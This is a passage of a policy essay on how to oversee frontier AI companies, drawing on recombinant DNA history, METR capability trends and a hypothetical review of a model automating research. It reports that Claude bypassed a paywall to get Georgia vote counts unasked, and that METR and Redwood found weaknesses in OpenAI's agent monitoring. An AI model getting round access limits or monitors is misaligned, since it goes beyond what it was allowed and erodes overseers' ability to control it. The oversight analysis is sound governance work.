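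Anthropic made its proposal two days before the government took away the company's models. A company can, without contradicting itself, support a power to block releases and object when officials use such a power without clear rules.

### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI wants Congress to build on laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies would have to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect employees who raise concerns and hire an independent auditor every year. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

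Congress would also make CAISI permanent. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes, and the company would have to publish the findings and its response. The company would still make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty.

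OpenAI proposes that private organisations certified by CAISI regularly assess the models that companies use internally. The assessments would also track recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects most strongly to the deadline. If three companies finished models in the same month and CAISI had staff to test only one in time, the other two could go on sale untested. The requirement would therefore be least effective when CAISI had the most models to test. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead.

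Khan also thinks publicity and lawsuits are too weak a check on the worst risks, because damages awarded after a catastrophe can't undo it. OpenAI's arrangement does avoid giving one government office control over what companies may release, and Khan accepts that this is a legitimate aim.

Much of the plan depends on measures and definitions that don't yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control over a model, and OpenAI does not define "severe risk". Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. If Congress overrode state laws before the federal tests were ready, companies could face fewer rules than they do now. OpenAI partly addresses this by saying the comprehensive federal system should be in place first, but Congress might not follow that order.

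Khan also questions the need for private assessors. With only about five frontier companies, government staff might be able to assess them sooner and more independently than a new industry whose customers are those same companies. But the workload depends on the number of models, and each company may release several a year and use others internally. Government pay also makes it hard to hire people with the necessary skills.

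### A self-regulator like Wall Street's

Hassabis wants an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Stockbrokers fund FINRA, which regulates them under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Frontier AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

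Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal along similar lines, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think this kind of body could work but raise five problems:

- Companies would be paying for their own oversight. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because the firms whose products they rated also paid them.
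- The body would hold dangerous findings and have early access to every leading model, which would make it a prime target for spies.
- Allied governments might not trust an American industry body, and the public might not trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.
- Companies now decide what evaluators may see, and they employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models.
- The science of testing is immature, and a result can become outdated when a company changes its model.

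Nguyen and colleagues want each job to be funded separately. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral money could pay for writing safety standards. Public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. Agreements would tie multiyear funding to guaranteed access, including to internal models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or access. The body would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result.

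This would reduce the conflict of interest, but they do not say where the neutral funding would come from. A body that ran short of it would face the usual temptation to ask the companies for money.

### ARI's plan for government examiners

ARI would regulate developers that have spent at least $100 million on training AI in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It admits that computing power is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because more efficient methods could produce an equally capable model with less. The regulator would therefore review the threshold regularly and eventually adopt one based on capabilities.

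The rules would cover internal models as well as public ones. Each developer would publish a safety framework that dealt with weapons, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The framework would have to specify which test results would trigger new precautions. The regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and could raise them in each review cycle. Technical rules could become looser as safety methods improved, but only if the public remained at least as safe as before. This would prevent companies from weakening their promises under competitive pressure, although it could be difficult to prove that a new method is equally safe.

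#### Checking the companies

Government examiners would ask whether a company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private organisations might later help with the first task, in three phases:

1. The government does all the examinations.
2. The government and a private examiner chosen by the company each examine it for every type of risk.
3. The company chooses one private examiner and the government assigns another.

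The government would keep doing some examinations even in the third phase, and it alone would judge whether a framework was adequate. Companies would pay private examiners through a fund that the regulator controlled. Examiners would rotate, with a limit on how much of their revenue could come from one company. These safeguards address much of Khan's worry about auditors who depend on their clients, but they would require a large, skilled government staff, and ARI does not estimate the cost.

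Companies would also report confidentially every quarter how far they had automated their own research, including the share of computing power that AI systems used without human direction. They would have to report any major change within four business days. Outsiders may have no other way to learn before a release that a company's research has suddenly sped up.

#### Emergency orders

Senior officials could temporarily halt the development, internal use or release of a model that threatened severe harm. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. If they did, it would stay in force for a limited time while the court considered whether there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

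States could still pass stricter laws, and following the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Independent auditing

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed a more detailed approach to auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Auditors would get secure access to a company's private information, check its safety and security claims, and judge its practices against relevant standards. The lowest of the proposal's four levels of assurance is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

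These levels would let outsiders compare audits that might otherwise sound alike. Under the September accord, one company could let its auditor inspect internal models and interview staff while another provided only documents, and both would have hired an external auditor by 31 December. Auditors can't block a release on their own, so their findings would matter most if a regulator, insurer or major customer was prepared to act on them.

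## Which design features would carry over to frontier AI

A review body for frontier AI would face a few rich companies that pay for their own research, whereas the NIH dealt with hundreds of university laboratories that needed its grants. That difference alone means the RAC could not be copied unchanged, though parts of its design could still work.

### How frontier AI differs

Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no research funder can make them comply by threatening to withdraw funding. There are only about five of these companies, while even GMAG dealt with about 45 laboratories, so a national body could know each company much better than the RAC knew a university. But the companies have far more money and political influence than a laboratory, and they employ most of the people who know how to test the models.

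Models are also easy to copy. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, which a company stores as computer files. If the company publishes the weights or someone steals them, nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. Biologists reduced a similar danger by weakening their bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory, but a stolen model works as well as the original.

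University biologists wanted to publish, so colleagues eventually learned what they had done, and HSE partly relied on this in the 1970s. But an AI company can use a model internally for months without publishing anything about it. The company has commercial reasons to hide its methods, and governments have security reasons to hide what some models can do.

### What RAND and two historians conclude

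Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, published by RAND, an American research organisation. He argues that the 1974 recombinant DNA pause worked because a small group of researchers agreed on the risks and kept to technical questions of safety. AI researchers have no such agreement. When an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, many signatories promptly ignored it. He thinks a serious accident could bring researchers to agree, but that a pause might still depend on trusted organisations to turn that agreement into rules.

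Vermeer also thinks governments control physical things much better than knowledge or software. Genetic engineering nearly always involves something physical, such as a cell culture or a patient. He cites US export controls on encryption as a warning. For about two decades, the government restricted exports of strong encryption products as if they were munitions. Determined users abroad got strong encryption anyway, American firms lost sales, and the weak versions made for export left security flaws that people were still finding in 2023.

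He therefore matches the type of governance to the type of AI:

- If AI is dangerous and needs enormous resources and hardware that governments can monitor, they could borrow from nuclear controls.
- If it poses little risk, private standards bodies like those behind the internet could govern it.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, bodies that researchers trust, such as the National Academies, could help them agree on norms, as happened with genetic engineering.

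Frontier AI resembles the nuclear case while a model's weights are private, because few organisations can afford the hardware to train one. Once the weights are public, many more organisations can run the model, as in the genetic engineering case. That change could happen in a day, so a review body would have most of its influence before the weights are published.

Vermeer draws a weaker contrast when he says that AI has both civilian and military uses and recombinant DNA did not. He acknowledges in a note that this describes policy at the time of Asilomar, whose organisers had deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda.

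Aidinoff and Kaiser put more weight on people outside the field. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, they reject self-policing, call for repeated reviews, and argue that oversight must extend beyond researchers. Their best example is Cambridge, where the residents' review board met in public twice a week in the autumn of 1976. The city might have banned recombinant DNA research completely if the board had failed to agree on acceptable rules. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and Aidinoff and Kaiser credit public participation with building the necessary trust. Harvard and MIT might have attracted the industry anyway, but the extra rules evidently didn't drive it away.

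The polygraph, or lie detector, is the opposite case. American courts mostly excluded its results, but employers adopted it widely and by 1983 were giving more than a million tests a year, despite limited evidence that it worked.

### Critics of the Asilomar model

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only AI conference at Asilomar that produced 23 voluntary principles. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that this let the institute and the industry set the agenda and left the public to react. They point out that a meeting in 2000, attended by many of the original organisers, had already judged the 1975 Asilomar model out of date. Opinions on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

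Stilgoe considers the AI meeting more inclusive than the 1975 Asilomar meeting but calls its principles weak and speculative (*Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*). He recalls Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the biologists were making public policy "in private". Kennedy exaggerated, since journalists were in the room, but the organisers had chosen the participants and the subject. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees this approach to scientific self-regulation, rather than any particular rule, as Asilomar's real legacy.

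Other writers still find the precedent useful. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* treats recombinant DNA as an example of people shaping a technology early. The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* argues that people have long directed AI's course, and disputes the idea that it took society by surprise.

The critics' objections apply more strongly to letting an invited group of developers decide which risks to consider than to a permanent body with outside members and legal powers, which neither conference created. But the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) inherited Asilomar's narrow agenda, so an AI body should not let companies write its list of risks.

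### How much can change between meetings

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, a rate of about tenfold a year.

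| Interval | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 30 days, the longest early access under the June 2026 order | 1.2-fold |
| Three months, the usual gap between RAC meetings | 1.8-fold |
| One year | 10-fold |
| Two years, the life of an advisory committee's charter | About 100-fold |
| Thirty months, during which the 1976 NIH Guidelines hardly changed | About 320-fold |

Public models can already complete tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers are easy to check. If the trend continued, they would reach about 48 hours by the next quarterly meeting and more than 2,700 hours, over a year of full-time work, by the end of a two-year charter.

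The past trend looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent each time. A 10 per cent change in either direction would put growth over two years between about 67-fold and 170-fold.

It is less clear what the trend means for real work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, shows that increasing task length by the same multiple is not always equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated tasks were 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies observed, and the gap was growing.

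Models are also weaker at tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, although the newest models came much closer to designing useful ones than models from a year earlier.

Forecasters have also been too cautious. In January, Cotra predicted that models would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too low.

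Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled only once a year, it would quadruple during a two-year charter. A committee that meets four times a year could still set policy, but it would need full-time staff with the power to act between meetings. Its approvals should also lapse when a company substantially changes the model or its use.

### Eight features

#### A substitute for funding conditions

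A government contract is the closest substitute for a grant. The pathogen policy of July 2026 lets the government sue to recover money from institutions that lie about their compliance, and an AI contract could include a similar term. But a company could give up the contract, and officials angry with the company for other reasons could use the term against it.

Export controls hurt developers more, as Anthropic found in June, but the history of encryption suggests that they weaken as a technology spreads. Controls on advanced chips could constrain a developer before it trains a model, but they would also weaken if better methods let developers train equally capable models with less hardware.

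The funding condition itself doesn't carry over to AI, but a company that ignores the review body must still lose something it needs. A statute could ensure this by requiring review before certain uses and releases, enforced with fines and orders to stop. The EPA's experience with nanomaterials favours using ordinary law, because the agency got further with companies through compulsory notices than through its voluntary programme. Contract terms would be a useful addition to the statute.

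#### Risk tiers that officials can revise

The NIH could revise its containment levels without asking Congress, although the rigid 1976 rules fell behind the evidence. Morgan reported in *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* that by the 1980s the technology had also outgrown the RAC's original charter.

Biologists could usually choose a containment level in advance from the source of the DNA, but an AI company can't be sure what a model can do until it has trained it. Even then, tests may leave the model's abilities uncertain. For the model whose result contradicted Cotra's forecast, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

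The NIH's tiers of precautions are still worth copying. Congress could write the general duty into law and let an oversight body decide which test results put a model in which tier. The NIH spent most of its time moving experiments down to lighter precautions, but an AI body must also be able to move a model up within days. When test results are too uncertain to place a model, the stricter tier should apply until better tests are available.

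#### Review of individual projects

GMAG had handled 102 proposals by early 1978, so a body overseeing only about five AI companies could examine their actual plans. It should review a few important decisions: using a new model to automate research, giving it to outside partners, releasing it to the public and publishing its weights. It could not review every experiment, because companies run too many and keep changing their models.

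The committee should then stop reviewing familiar cases. The Institute of Medicine said the same of gene therapy trials but still thought the RAC could be a model for reviewing trials of newer technologies, according to Medical Xpress' *New IOM report assesses oversight of clinical gene transfer protocols* (2013). That is a good argument for reviewing the first case of each kind closely and later ones lightly.

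The National Academies' *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* explains that gene therapy researchers had to submit each trial to two federal bodies and two local ones. This duplication annoyed them, and it would annoy AI companies too. A company that already deals with CAISI, an auditor and state regulators should be able to send them all the same filing.

#### Open meetings

The RAC's public sessions let outsiders follow its arguments, but full openness would be a mistake for AI. A public discussion of how a model finds security flaws could help attackers, and one about training methods could help competitors.

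Complete secrecy has a poor record too. *Issues in Science and Technology* reports that in the early years of fission research, Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on it had become scarce and took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible. After the war, American officials used secrecy rules against scientists who criticised nuclear policy, and often kept relevant information from the scientists' lawyers.

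METR's work at Anthropic shows how a company can control the public record. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

The company's public and private reports also differed. In August it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a speed-up of more than twofold "plausible", and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public version gave readers less reason to think the speed-up might have been more than twofold.

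An AI body should therefore debate its rules, tiers and general policy in public and examine confidential evidence in private. It should publish each decision with the votes and reasons, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, as METR does. A company could ask the body to withhold something, but the body should decide.

#### Members from outside the field

At the Cambridge hearing in 1976, a protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* quotes the historian Luis Campos, who thinks today's debates about AI involve the same dispute over who gets a say. Aidinoff and Kaiser want the reviews to give real power to civic organisations that have long defended people's rights.

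There is also a practical argument for including experts from other fields. The RAC wrote needlessly strict rules for *E. coli* partly because it had too few specialists in infection. A committee of only AI researchers could similarly misjudge how a hacker, a hospital or a power company would behave.

Finding independent AI experts would be harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Banning everyone with past ties to a company would exclude much of the field, but the body could bar people with current financial interests or recent job talks.

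Outside members are worth including if they can see the same material as the other members. GMAG's union members did not see commercially sensitive proposals because they would not sign a confidentiality declaration. An AI oversight committee should settle its confidentiality terms before it appoints anyone, and those terms should let members report dangers to the authorities. The committee would also need its own technical staff, so that lay members don't have to rely on the AI company to explain the evidence.

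#### Local committees under a national body

Committees inside companies could handle the many small decisions that never reach a national body. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, proposed an ethics committee for AI research and considered the institutional biosafety committee as one possible model.

Critics can already object that members of a university biosafety committee review their colleagues' work. Members of a similar committee inside an AI company might also own shares whose value depends on the next release. Biosafety committees include local residents because an accident could harm the neighbourhood, but the people who use an AI model or are harmed by it could be anywhere.

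A local committee at each frontier AI company is useful as a first filter. It should include outside members, refer anything new or disputed to the national body, and keep minutes that the national body can read. National examiners should check a sample of the projects the committee didn't refer, because some biosafety committees went years without meeting. Since there are so few companies to watch, the national body doesn't need to delegate the most serious decisions to these committees.

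#### Incident reporting

There is a strong case for carrying over incident reporting, because the same failure could appear at several companies that don't share information. *Future Oversight of Recombinant DNA Research* (2014) describes how, after Jesse Gelsinger's death, the RAC had a safety board that pooled and analysed reports of harm from different gene therapy trials.

Deciding which incidents to count is difficult. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's model Claude bypassed a paywall to get vote counts from the state of Georgia during an internal statistics project, although nobody had asked it to. It did not reach any individual voter's records. A rule limited to serious harm would miss this case, but the oversight body would want to know about a model that gets around restrictions without being told to.

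Companies also have to notice incidents before they can report them. Bot Mutiny describes a three-week exercise in which METR and another group, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents. OpenAI fixed the ones that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

Companies should be required to report near misses as well as harm. The gene therapy deaths suggest that researchers report more readily in confidence, so the oversight body could keep near misses confidential while publishing serious incidents and overall totals. Companies should also report how many tasks their models performed, because ten incidents in a thousand tasks call for a different response than ten in a billion.

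#### Money and protection from abolition

NEHI had no budget, and NExTRAC depended on a charter that the NIH director could let lapse. Hammond observes that even the end of the much older RAC attracted little notice outside American scientific circles. A body that could stop an AI release would have more powerful opponents than any of these three did.

An independent evaluator needs a legal right to information as well as funding that does not come from the companies it evaluates. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it still acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

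Congress could charge each developer a fixed levy, collect it through the Treasury and commit the money for several years. It should also put the companies' duties in the statute. When Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) closed, laboratories still had to notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) because the duty was in the regulations. Committee members should have fixed terms, and closing the committee should require an act of Congress.

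The oversight body should not outlast the need for it. Reviewers could assess every few years whether the hazard has fallen and who would take over any remaining work.

### A company asks to automate its research

Suppose Congress has created such a body, and a company wants an unreleased model to design, run and interpret experiments for the model's successor while researchers read a weekly summary. A draft charter might contain these rules, with illustrative numbers.

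| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The company must apply before a model may start experiments on a successor without a person approving each one |
| Filing | Test results, the computing power requested, what the model may access, how people will monitor and stop it, and past incidents |
| Deadline | 30 days, with one extension of 15 days |
| Reviewers | Two AI researchers, a computer security specialist, an expert from another hazardous industry and a member of the public |
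| Published record | Decision, votes, reasons, conditions and a list of withheld evidence, within ten days |
| Appeal | To a specialist court within 14 days, with the conditions in force meanwhile |
| Relaxation | Possible after 90 days, based on the incident record |

#### Taking the request through

The company's internal committee checks the plan and sends it to the national body. Examiners who already work at the company compare the plan with the company's records. They find that it leaves out how much computing power the company devotes to safety research, and ask for the figure. All five reviewers then read the complete file and question the research team in private.

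The reviewers vote 4 to 1 to approve a limited version. For 90 days, the model may use up to a fifth of the company's research computing power. A person must approve any change to the successor's training goals, the monitoring or what the model may access. The company must store logs where the model can't alter them. The dissenting reviewer thinks the monitoring is too weak, and the body publishes that opinion without the technical details.

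When the company appeals against the limit on computing power, the judges check whether the reviewers considered the relevant evidence and gave reasons for the limit, much as the court did in the case of the frost-preventing bacteria. They don't decide how dangerous the model is. A member of the public could appeal against an approval on the same grounds. If only the company could appeal, reviewers would learn to be more afraid of refusing applications than of approving them.

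After 90 days the model has run 3,000 experiments without a serious incident. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious incidents is probably below one in 1,000 experiments (3/3,000). This assumes the company would have noticed an incident and future experiments will resemble past ones. The reviewers raise the limit on computing power and let staff approve similar requests. They keep human approval for changes to the monitoring, because a mistake there could hide all later ones.

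#### Where it could fail

There may be no clear moment when the trigger is met. Researchers might first let the model write code, then suggest experiments, then run small ones overnight, with a person approving whole batches at a glance. At every stage, the company could honestly believe it had not handed over control. Quarterly figures on how much computing power AI directs would help examiners notice the gradual change.

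If the trigger were based on measured capability, a company could delay its application for months by disputing a test. Even specialists with unusual access may be unable to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The draft charter avoids some of these disputes by making the trigger depend on what the company lets the model do.

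Thirty days may also be too short. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Doing the same work in 30 days would take six or seven people, if the company answered their questions promptly. Resident examiners could do much of this work before a filing arrived, but they might grow too close to the people they watch.

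If the body misses its deadline, the company should be allowed to continue at the last level the body approved. Automatic approval would reward companies for overwhelming the body, and an indefinite wait would let officials block a project without giving a reason. A company making its first application would have no approved level to continue at, so it should be able to ask the court to order a decision.

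The company could also withhold the information reviewers most need. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could only disclose that the check had been dropped. A statutory body could order the company to provide the data and fine it for refusing, but it would have to know that the data existed.

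Political pressure might be harder to resist. A president who wanted a favoured company to move faster could leave seats empty or press reviewers to approve its application. Fixed terms and published votes would make such interference more visible but would not prevent it.

Finally, the company might move the work abroad, or a foreign competitor might automate its research without seeking approval. The statute could cover American companies wherever they ran their models, but the body could not inspect a foreign rival. American companies would use that to argue for looser conditions, as British industry did against GMAG. Reviewers could respond by showing that a particular condition causes little delay, but some useful precautions will be slow.
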